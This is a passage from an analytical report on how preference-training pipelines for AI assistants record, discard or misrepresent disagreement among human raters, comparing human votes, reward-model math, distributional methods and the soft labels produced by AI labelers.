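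Critics object that demographic averages encourage stereotyping. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring one person's view from a group's average. Someone who assumed that every person in country Y would choose the second answer to item C would be wrong about 35% of them. In the lynching conversation, 30% of Black raters did not call the reply unsafe, and 36% of White raters did. Averages for broad categories can also hide differences within them. Homan and colleagues estimate that women reported more safety problems than men among White and South Asian raters, but fewer among East Asian raters. The same danger arises when a developer prompts a model to answer as a member of a group.

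The objection is right about predicting individuals, but group data can still show who disagrees with the majority label. On item C, 15% of raters in country X and 65% in country Y disagree with it. A developer can count those people without assuming anything about the next person from either country.

Group data can also show when a majority depends on who was recruited. DICES-350 balanced its raters by race, so only 24% were White. If 60% had been White, and White and non-White raters had each judged the lynching conversation unsafe at the same rates as before, the overall share calling it unsafe would have fallen from 59% to 48%, which is no longer a majority.

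Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of recruitment. They repeatedly drew small groups of PRISM participants, used each group's average ratings to choose one language model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. When they drew only White participants from the US sample, the chosen models tended to do slightly better for the sample as a whole than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for non-White participants. Looking only at the overall average would have missed that difference. No model satisfied everyone, and even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's top choice.

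Knowing which people a label overrules does not show that they are right. Davani and colleagues decline to treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's, and they say that a group's greater readiness to call content offensive does not by itself justify a separate moderation policy for that group. Separate labels for each country would also still overrule some raters. For item C, using each country's majority label would overrule about 25 of the 100 raters, compared with 40 under a single label.

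## Whether human-feedback pipelines used rater disagreement

A developer can tell which raters a label overrules only by collecting several votes on each item and keeping them after choosing the winning label. Most of the best-known projects that trained assistants on human feedback did neither. Their reward models could still pick up some disagreement among raters, and developers used it informally, so switching to AI labels does lose something, but less than critics usually suppose.

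### What five projects did with the votes

OpenAI had a single contractor label most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, so some requests like item B were probably never labeled. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained on four at a time. The model predicted the choices of the contractors it was trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The groups evidently had similar preferences, but they all came from one small pool of contractors.

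*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected preferences during conversations. A crowdworker chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked one to continue with, so each comparison normally had one vote. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

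Meta used a similar method for the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023). A rater wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons. It preferred two-way choices because they let it cover as many different prompts as possible. That goal is also a reason not to collect several votes on the same prompt. Raters agreed more often when the two answers were clearly different.

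*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents an open dataset of messages that more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and judged. Several people ranked the answers to a prompt, and the project merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that settles the pairs with the largest majorities first and ignores any later result that would contradict them. The resulting single ranking does not show whether the top answer won narrowly or easily.

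HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original release of about 10,000 pairs excluded examples with high disagreement and gave only combined scores. Zhang's team obtained the individual votes from the dataset's creators and analyzed 12,000 pairs, including the high-disagreement examples.

| Project | Votes on each comparison | What happened to disagreement |
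|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly one | Invisible on most comparisons |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Normally one, from the person in the conversation | Weakest preferences dropped, the rest weighted equally |
| Llama 2 | The person who wrote the prompt chose | Strength of each preference used in training |
| OpenAssistant | Several | Merged into one ranking |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five | Worst cases left out of the original release, other votes combined |

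### Checking raters and rewriting guidelines

Developers paid a good deal of attention to disagreement outside training. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. In an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. They found that the most common label from three raters matched their own judgment 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out usually made the reward model less accurate.

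Low agreement can also be a sign of a bad rule. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of answers labeled for harm, began with criteria that its developers later judged too simple. Changing them raised agreement between researchers and raters by about 15%. Over two months, the agreement rate in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. That rise may have come partly from clearer rules and partly from raters learning to predict what the researchers wanted.

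OpenAssistant's scoring system put pressure on volunteers to conform, because they could lose points for answers that others voted down. Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. People who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between sophisticated answers is harder. Dismissing raters for low agreement would therefore have removed some of the people who wrote the most demanding conversations.

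Most of these practices were meant to reduce disagreement, and none of them taught an assistant that a question divides people, but they did give developers useful warnings. If a guideline is vague, a group of raters will apply it in different ways, while an AI labeler may apply one reading consistently and give the developer no reason to recheck the guideline. A developer can avoid that loss fairly cheaply by having people label a small pilot sample before a model labels the rest.

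### What the Bradley-Terry formula does with a split

Suppose a reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, and call the gap between them d = r_A − r_B. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the developer keeps all the votes on item C, 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, training minimises this loss:

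loss = −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

The slope of the loss with respect to d is P − 0.6. Training therefore increases the gap d while P is below 0.6, decreases it while P is above 0.6, and settles at P = 0.6, where d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss becomes −ln P, and its slope is P − 1. P never reaches 1, so widening the gap always reduces the loss further. The loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.405, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. In practice the gap stops growing because training ends and because the model has to fit other pairs with the same parameters. The 40 people who chose the other answer no longer affect where it stops.

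| | Votes | Gap from individual votes | Gap from the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 95/5 | 2.94 | grows without limit |
| Item B | 55/45 | 0.20 | grows without limit |
| Item C | 60/40 | 0.405 | grows without limit |
| Item C, country X only | 85/15 | 1.73 | grows without limit |
| Item C, country Y only | 35/65 | −0.62 | grows without limit, in favour of the second answer |

One vote per pair can preserve more information about disagreement than a majority label does. Suppose 100 different prompts all resemble item C so closely that the reward model cannot predict how each vote will go. If each prompt has one vote, about 60 votes favour the duty to a parent and 40 favour the user's own life, and the best gap is again 0.405. If each prompt instead has five raters and the developer keeps only the majority label, the best gap rises to 0.77, because a panel of five picks the majority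 view 68% of the time. With 101 raters per prompt, the gap would be nearly 4. Collecting more votes per prompt and reducing them to a majority label therefore makes the training data more one-sided.

Anthropic's results fit this reasoning. Its researchers checked whether the probabilities implied by the reward model's scores matched how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring answer. They matched very closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. The models had evidently learned from single votes roughly how predictable the crowdworkers' choices were.

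The second premise of the argument against AI labelers is therefore partly right. Pipelines with one vote per pair did pass on some information about disagreement, although it was not visible in any individual item. The assistant may not have benefited, because the next step of training rewards higher scores. Even a gap of 0.405 pushes the assistant towards the first answer, and repeated training can make it give that answer almost every time.

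### Why a small gap is hard to interpret

A 60/40 vote and the reward gap of 0.405 that it produces could both come from two groups with firm opposing preferences or from people who all lean mildly towards the first answer. The gap could also appear when people agree completely but the reward model can't predict which answer they favour. A well-calibrated model that is right on 60% of a group of pairs should give those pairs a gap of 0.405, even if people would vote unanimously on each pair.

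Strength ratings should help distinguish raters who are split into firm opposing camps from raters who mildly agree, since the camps would give strong preferences in both directions and mild agreement would give weak ones. *Llama 2* used the ratings in a way that works against this distinction. It subtracted a margin m from the chosen answer's lead d, so the loss for each vote was −ln[1/(1 + e^−(d−m))]. In the larger of the two sets of margins that Meta tried, m was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

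If raters split 60/40 on item C and all of them call their choice significantly better, the best gap rises from 0.405 to about 2.3. Under the ordinary formula, that gap corresponds to 91% support for the first answer, although only 60% of raters chose it. If all 100 raters instead call their choice negligibly better, the gap stays at 0.405. The margin therefore makes an item look more settled when raters hold strong opposing preferences than when they see little difference between the answers. Meta's smaller margins have the same effect to a lesser degree, raising the gap to about 0.73.

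Meta used the margins to separate good answers from bad ones more clearly. With the larger margins, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average. Meta noticed that the margins pushed scores towards two extremes, and suggested further work on calibration because later training can be sensitive to such shifts.

As the model improved, raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal. For its next generation of models, Meta trained only on pairs where the rater called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This filter removes weak preferences, which are different from disagreements between raters. If item C went to one rater with firm views on family duty, the pair would stay in the data, and its label would depend on which side the rater took.

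### What divided the raters

Disputed pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The dispute was severe on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, meaning that different raters significantly preferred opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

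| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
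| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. Disputes about safety are closer to item C. In one, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer says there are none while the other lists some. Safety disputes are fairly common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so the choice of prompts largely determines how much moral disagreement a dataset can show.

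The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, which play a part in only 14% to 24% of them. But they inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters for their reasons. Some disagreements about length, for example, may come from careless reading. Three of the researchers independently labeled the same pairs, and their agreement on the causes was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

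### Reward models on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from a small open language model and tested each on 500 held-back pairs per dataset. One version learned to predict the raters' 1-to-5 helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. When trained on combined scores, it scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart if raters agreed on which was better. The average gap was 1.34 points on the severely disputed pairs, only about 15% smaller, and 0.86 points on pairs that most raters called a tie.

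Larger reward models were no less confident. Skywork, a ready-made Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters, assigned an average probability of 84% to the answer it scored higher on MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, and 76% on pairs that most raters considered tied.

Keeping every vote helped less than the derivation above might suggest. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave its preferred answer fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with all the votes. On agreed ties it fell from 66% to 58%. The model became less confident about everything without getting better at recognising which pairs would divide people. The formula gives the score gap that fits a known split, but a reward model has to predict the split on a new pair from the text. With a single score per answer, it can't represent that prediction separately from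 its guess about which answer is better.

### When there are more than two answers

With three or more answers, combining different people's votes can change which answer comes first. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when votes depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who cast them, ordinary preference training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

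When every pair of answers gets the same number of comparisons, the answer with the most wins gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. This is because, at the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

To see the consequence, add a balanced answer to item C that sets out both obligations and leaves the decision to the user. Suppose 60 raters rank the duty answer first, the balanced answer second and the own-life answer last. The other 40 put the balanced answer first, the own-life answer second and the duty answer last. The Borda scores are as follows:

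- Balanced answer: 40% prefer it to the duty answer and 100% to the own-life answer, an average of 70%.
- Duty answer: 60% prefer it to each of the others, an average of 60%.
- Own-life answer: 40% prefer it to the duty answer and nobody prefers it to the balanced one, an average of 20%.

The reward model therefore ranks the balanced answer first. Its scores imply that about 58% of raters prefer it to the duty answer, but only 40% do. If the developer had never generated the own-life answer, which no rater ranked first, the duty answer would have beaten the balanced answer 60/40.

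The developer probably did not know they were using the Borda count, and the result depends on which alternatives the model happened to write. These are problems even though the Borda count is a respectable voting rule and many people would welcome the compromise in this example.

Keeping only one winning answer per prompt causes a different problem when people would accept more than one. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants could accept as many of three answers as they liked, and the researchers compared all the acceptances with the single winner for each prompt. Answer A won 57 of the 107 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. Yet B had the most acceptances overall, and each answer had majority support on 73 to 80 prompts. A developer who saw only the winners would think C was unpopular, although participants accepted it about 60% of the time.

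One discarded answer explained a village proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. Two of the three participants accepted it, and all three accepted another answer that gave practical advice about local culture. Training that allows only one winner would treat the proverb explanation as the losing answer.

The study clearly shows that counting winners hides support, but its contrast between A and C is probably exaggerated. Answers tied for most accepted on 41% of prompts, so A's lead depends heavily on how the researchers broke ties. They did not train a reward model, so the study doesn't show how much an assistant's behaviour would change.

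### Predicting a spread or choosing a jury

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an alternative that they called distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model predicts an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

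where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large variance.

For a single pair, though, simple votes cannot separate the average from the spread. A 60/40 split means the fraction inside the brackets is 0.253, which could come from a gap of 0.76 with a combined spread of 3 or a gap of 0.127 with a combined spread of 0.5. The model can distinguish these cases only by comparing the same or similar answers across many pairs.

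Zhang and colleagues therefore also used ties and strength ratings. They counted a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and a difference of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. With the wide spread, the model predicts that about 40% of raters will significantly prefer the first answer and 23% the second. With the narrow spread, it predicts that about two thirds will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. The votes can therefore show whether raters are divided or indifferent. The researchers also took into account that a rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other.

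For HelpSteer2, they built another version that predicts how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive if it assigns substantial probability to both a score of 1 and a score of 5.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of a dispute.

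| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

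The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, which confirms that a small gap between scores is a poor sign that raters disagree. The best distributional models had an AUROC about 0.16 higher on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. On MultiPref, the gain is only 0.12 compared with Skywork, whose AUROC was 0.494. Even the best model, with an AUROC of 0.648, puts a disputed pair and an agreed one in the wrong order about 35% of the time. A developer could use it to choose pairs for extra human votes, but it is too unreliable to replace those votes.

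Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts individual raters' labels instead of the spread of labels. The model learns how each rater in a dataset tends to label, and the developer chooses what kinds of people should sit on a jury. The system then selects matching raters, predicts their votes on a new item and combines them into a verdict.

On item C, expected support for the first answer is 60% if the jury is drawn equally from both countries. If three quarters of the jurors come from country Y, it drops to 47.5%, which puts the second answer narrowly ahead. An ordinary reward model also has an implicit jury, made up of whoever labelled the data. With jury learning, the developer must choose the jury openly and defend the choice. However, the method requires records of who cast each vote and enough votes per person to learn their habits, so it cannot be used on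 a dataset that stores only majority labels.

### AI judges on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues also gave the pairs to an AI judge, using a standard prompt that allows ties, and counted how often the judge picked a winner.

| How human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disputed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Severely disputed | 76.0% | 65.0% |

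The judge picked a winner about as often on severely disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. It picked a winner somewhat less often on the broader group of disputed pairs in HelpSteer2, and it called ties more often when people did. It could apparently detect when two answers were about equally good, but it rarely withheld a verdict when people's preferences conflicted.

When raters disagreed about whether an assistant should have refused a request, the judge favoured the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both answers refused, it favoured those that suggested professional help or another solution over those that only said they could not comply. For underspecified prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant.

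Such preferences can distort the benchmarks that developers use to compare assistants. The researchers used their distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge. In 21 of them, some assistants complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, one assistant asked for clarification, and that assistant lost in five. These counts are small and the prompts were chosen for being divisive, but the benchmark would have penalised an assistant whose developer wanted it to ask before guessing.

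## What an AI labeler's confidence measures

The AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' test had to pick a winner or call a tie. An AI labeler in a training pipeline often produces a probability instead, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. Whether these numbers carry any information about how people would vote depends on how the pipeline computes them, even though they look like a label distribution.

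### How Constitutional AI computes a label

Bai and colleagues gave their labeler a few worked examples, followed by a multiple-choice question in the same format. The question contained a conversation, one principle for choosing, two responses marked (A) and (B), and the unfinished sentence "The answer is:". In the main version, the labeler was a base model, so it treated the question as a document to continue.

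A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The researchers took the probabilities of (A) and (B), ignored all other continuations, and rescaled the two so that they added up to 1:

soft label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives (A) a probability of 0.30 and (B) 0.20, the soft label for (A) is 0.6. The reward model trains on 0.6 and 0.4 instead of the 1 and 0 that a single human vote would give. The best score gap for that label is 0.405, the same as for a 60/40 vote, so the gap does not reveal whether the label came from 100 people or from one model.

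Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, which only name a winner. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the labeler was right about 80% of the time when it gave 0.8. They checked the calibration on comparison questions they had written themselves, each with one designated better answer. The check measured how often the labeler agreed with their answer key, so it could not show whether 40% of people would reject an answer that the labeler scored at 0.6.

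### When the labeler reasons first

In a second version, the labeler was an assistant already trained to be helpful, and the prompt told it to think step by step before choosing. It usually said which response was better at the end of its reasoning, so the probability that followed was close to 0% or 100%. Assistants trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which helped more than limits of 20% and 80%.

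Clamping probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 can give a date and a moral dilemma the same label. If the labeler's reasoning ends at 0.98 for the first answer on both item A (the date) and item C (the dilemma), both labels become 0.6. That happens to match the human split on item C, but it is far from the 95/5 split on item A. Since nearly every probability starts close to 0 or 1, nearly every label ends up at exactly 0.4 or 0.6, and so shows only which answer the labeler chose, with the same allowance for error each time.

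Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much reasoning narrows a judge's probabilities. They had GPT-4o choose between two responses, either directly or after a brief explanation, and calculated the standard deviation of its probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Explaining first lowered the average from 0.065 to 0.002 on one benchmark and from 0.114 to 0.012 on another. By comparison, a 60/40 vote has a standard deviation of 0.49 and a 95/5 vote 0.22. Even without reasoning, GPT-4o was on average more one-sided than the raters on item A. Some of this one-sidedness is justified, because both benchmarks contain many pairs with a clear winner. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had far higher standard deviations on the first benchmark, 0.318 without an explanation and 0.215 with one.

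### The soft labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*

Lee and colleagues computed their labels in nearly the same way, from the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", and averaged each label over both orders of presentation. A label of 0.6 could therefore mean that the labeler gave an answer 0.6 in both orders, or that it gave the answer 0.95 when it came first and 0.25 when it came second. In the second case, the order affected the labeler's preference more than the content of the answers did. This position bias was strongest in the smaller labelers.

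The researchers used the soft labels for training, but converted each one to a verdict to measure agreement with human raters, so 0.6 counted as 1. Their best labeler matched the human choice on 78% of the summarization examples, compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people. A labeler can match human raters more often than they match each other even if its labels carry no information about how much they disagree. Across items A, B and C, a labeler that always picked the majority answer would match a random rater 70% of the time, while two random raters would match each other only 64% of the time.

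Lee and colleagues also tested a version without a reward model, in which the labeler rated each answer from 1 to 10 and training used the average, weighted by the probability the labeler gave each possible rating. That average doesn't show how uncertain the labeler was. An answer certain to get a 6 and an answer equally likely to get a 2 or a 10 both score 6.

### What developers have disclosed since

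Developers have published less detail about their current systems. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". The announcement does not explain how a ranking becomes a label or whether the label retains any probability. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning.

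OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, from late 2024, describes safety training that uses a reward model with access to the company's written policies and needs no human-labeled answers. OpenAI's alignment blog also presents a method for training a model to write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. The method rewards rubrics that lead an AI judge to agree with an existing reward model, so it doesn't reward them for reflecting rater disagreement that the reward model missed.

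*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI project, comes closer to recording why people differ. It pairs contested prompts with rubrics drawn from a crowd, so that readers can inspect the values behind people's preferences. Hitzig and colleagues present it as a prototype, and it is not evidence of how OpenAI trains its products.

Some published methods don't use a probability. *OpenRubrics* (2025) defines its reward for a pair of answers as a binary preference label, and *MatrixReward* (2026) prompts its judge to choose A, B or a tie on each criterion. A developer could still compute a score of 0.6 for an answer that wins three of five equally weighted criteria, but that score would be the share of criteria the answer won rather than the share of people who prefer it.

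The large developers do not appear to have published what share of their preference labels now comes from AI, or whether those labels are single choices or probabilities. It is also unclear whether their AI labelers reason before answering and, if so, whether the developers clamp the resulting probabilities or average them over several answers. These details matter because when a labeler reasons first, the probabilities from a single answer may have almost no spread to preserve.

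### Three quantities that can all be 0.6

Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as using an AI proxy in place of the probability that a human prefers an answer. The AI's number can mean different things, although the notation makes the substitution look simple.

| Quantity | What 0.6 means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | Answers that get 0.6 really are better 60% of the time | Compare with an answer key |
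| Frequency over repeated samples | The model picks this answer in 60 of 100 runs | Run it again |
| Share of people | 60 of 100 raters pick this answer | Ask the raters |

Confidence and frequency are easy to confuse because they can come from the same calculation. If a model answers without reasoning and a program samples its replies in proportion to their probabilities, an answer with a probability of 0.6 will turn up in about 60% of runs. Once the model reasons first, the two can separate:

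P(A) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(A | reasoning)

Suppose that in 60% of its runs on item C the model concludes in favour of the duty to a parent, in 40% it concludes in favour of the user's own life, and it is 99% confident each time. A single run then gives the duty to a parent a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, while the average over many runs is about 0.6. That average would match the human split, but the runs are variations in one model's reasoning, and there is no reason to expect their proportions to reflect how many people are on each side.

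Developers have little reason to average an AI labeler's results over several runs. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five lines of reasoning slightly improved accuracy on their test questions, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging reduced agreement with human raters.

Confidence and population share also require different responses. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) write that when a model gives every answer the same probability, it could mean that people find all the answers plausible or that nobody should trust the model's prediction. They argue that a single distribution cannot represent both well, and recommend using it for human variation and estimating the model's errors separately.

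Even a labeler that tries to predict human votes can arrive at 0.6 for two reasons. Suppose one labeler is certain that people split 60/40 on item C. Another believes that people all agree, with a 60% chance that they all choose the first answer and a 40% chance that they all choose the second. Both give a 0.6 probability that the next rater will choose the first answer. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, uses a standard formula to separate the two:

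total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + the labeler's ignorance

The total entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases. For the labeler that is certain of the split, all of it comes from disagreement among raters, so one more human vote would add no information. The other labeler's entropy comes entirely from ignorance, which one vote would remove.

Lail, of Composo AI, tested whether a model's ignorance could be separated from the variability of outcomes, using 500 simulated three-sided dice with known odds. A GPT-5.6 model read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged about 91 when the description gave no information about the odds and 0.4 when it revealed only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Lail's own estimates, which combined the model's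 predictions with some observed rolls, separated the two better. As more rolls came in, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated variability stayed close to the true value. The same approach could be applied to an AI labeler, but it would need some human votes in place of the rolls.

### Why calibration does not recover the split

Suppose a labeler gives the first answer a confidence of 0.99 on each of items A, B and C. It picks the majority answer every time, but its scores don't show that two of the items divide people. A developer might try to correct this overconfidence by calibrating the labeler.

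The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps. "Correct" normally means matching the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this measure penalises a model for accurately predicting human disagreement. The table applies their argument to three imaginary labelers that always pick the majority answer.

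| Labeler's probability for the first answer | Item A | Item B | Item C | Calibration error against majority labels | Calibration error against individual votes | Average distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the human share | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Always 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |

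The usual measure checks confidence against majority labels. By that measure, the labeler that always gives 0.99 is almost perfect, while the labeler that reproduces the human shares does badly because it is always right but only 70% confident on average. If confidence is checked against individual votes instead, the second labeler no longer does badly. But a labeler that always gives 0.70, the first answer's share of all the votes, is then perfectly calibrated, even though it gives the same confidence for the Berlin Wall question as for the one about family duty.

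The 2022 paper reports the same problem on real data, the ChaosNLI items drawn from SNLI. An ideal predictor that exactly matched the share of human raters who chose each label had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify such items, had a lower error of 0.14, although its predictions were much further from the human shares.

The researchers then applied temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Both severe mismatches and near-perfect matches became rarer. Dividing by a constant cannot add information that the scores lack, so a labeler that scores items A and C identically will still score them identically after scaling.

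Baan and colleagues propose instead comparing predictions with the shares of human votes on each item. This is a better test of whether a probability reflects disagreement, but it requires several human votes on every test item, so a developer who has replaced all the raters cannot run it.

### What soft labels and varied principles do capture

Defenders of AI feedback can point out that the labels in *Constitutional AI* preserved the model's uncertainty and were based on 16 principles instead of one. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principles made the reward model noticeably more robust. There is also evidence that a judge's probabilities contain useful information. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's average judgment was more accurate than its single most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons.

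An AI labeler's confidence carries some information about human disagreement. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three models state probabilities for whether news sentences were factual, opinion or mixed. When a model gave "factual" or "opinion" a higher probability, more of the five human raters tended to choose that label. There was no clear trend for "mixed". The probabilities were also closer to the human vote shares than hard labels were, but this is a weak comparison because a hard label puts 100% on one choice. A separate test is needed to show how closely AI judges match human distributions on preference pairs.

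A model's uncertainty can track human disagreement when the same features make an item difficult for both the model and people. They diverge when the model is confident about something that divides people, as it might be on item C. They can also match for unrelated reasons. Neither answer about Mercury is harmful, so a labeler applying a harmlessness principle to item B might give each about 0.5. That is close to the human split of 55/45, but it would only mean that the principle did not distinguish between the two answers.

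In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) found that models trained on human soft labels for handwritten digits reflected human uncertainty, while models trained on synthetic ones did not. Digits are far simpler than moral questions, but the result is a reason not to treat all soft labels as interchangeable.

Varying the principles, by contrast, captures conflict within the developer's own instructions. Each prompt had only one comparison, and therefore one principle, so the reward model could learn about such conflicts only from patterns across similar items. A developer could instead apply all 16 principles to item C. If ten favoured the duty to a parent, the average verdict would be 0.625, close to the human 60/40 split. But Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc, and many were quite similar. Adding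 four near-copies of a principle that favoured the user's own life would lower the average to 0.5, even if opinions in countries X and Y stayed the same.

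## False consensus: AI judges that decide where people are divided

A false consensus is a one-sided verdict, or a near-unanimous set of AI labels, on an item that divides people. For example, an AI labeler produces a false consensus if it gives the first answer to item C a confidence of 0.99 when 40 of the 100 raters chose the other answer.

### How it differs from bias and error

The definition needs two cutoffs. One reasonable choice is to call an item divided if no answer gets more than 70% of the human votes, and to call the AI labels one-sided if at least 95% of them favour one answer, or if a soft label gives one answer at least 0.95. With these cutoffs, an AI confidence of 0.99 is false consensus on items B and C but not on item A.

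Bias is a consistent lean across many items. Suppose people split 60/40 in favour of the parent on each of a series of family dilemmas. A labeler that gives the parent's side 0.7 every time is biased, but its labels still show that people disagree. Another labeler gives 0.99 to the parent's side on 60% of the dilemmas and 0.99 to the other side on the rest. It has no overall lean relative to people, but each of its labels is a false consensus.

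*PoliticsBench* (2026) had three AI judges score political answers, with positive scores for left-leaning answers and negative scores for right-leaning ones. On average, they gave a left-leaning answer 50.1, a right-leaning answer −62.3 and a balanced answer 15.5. The judges agreed closely, so they seem to share an off-centre idea of balance, unless the "balanced" answer itself leaned slightly left.

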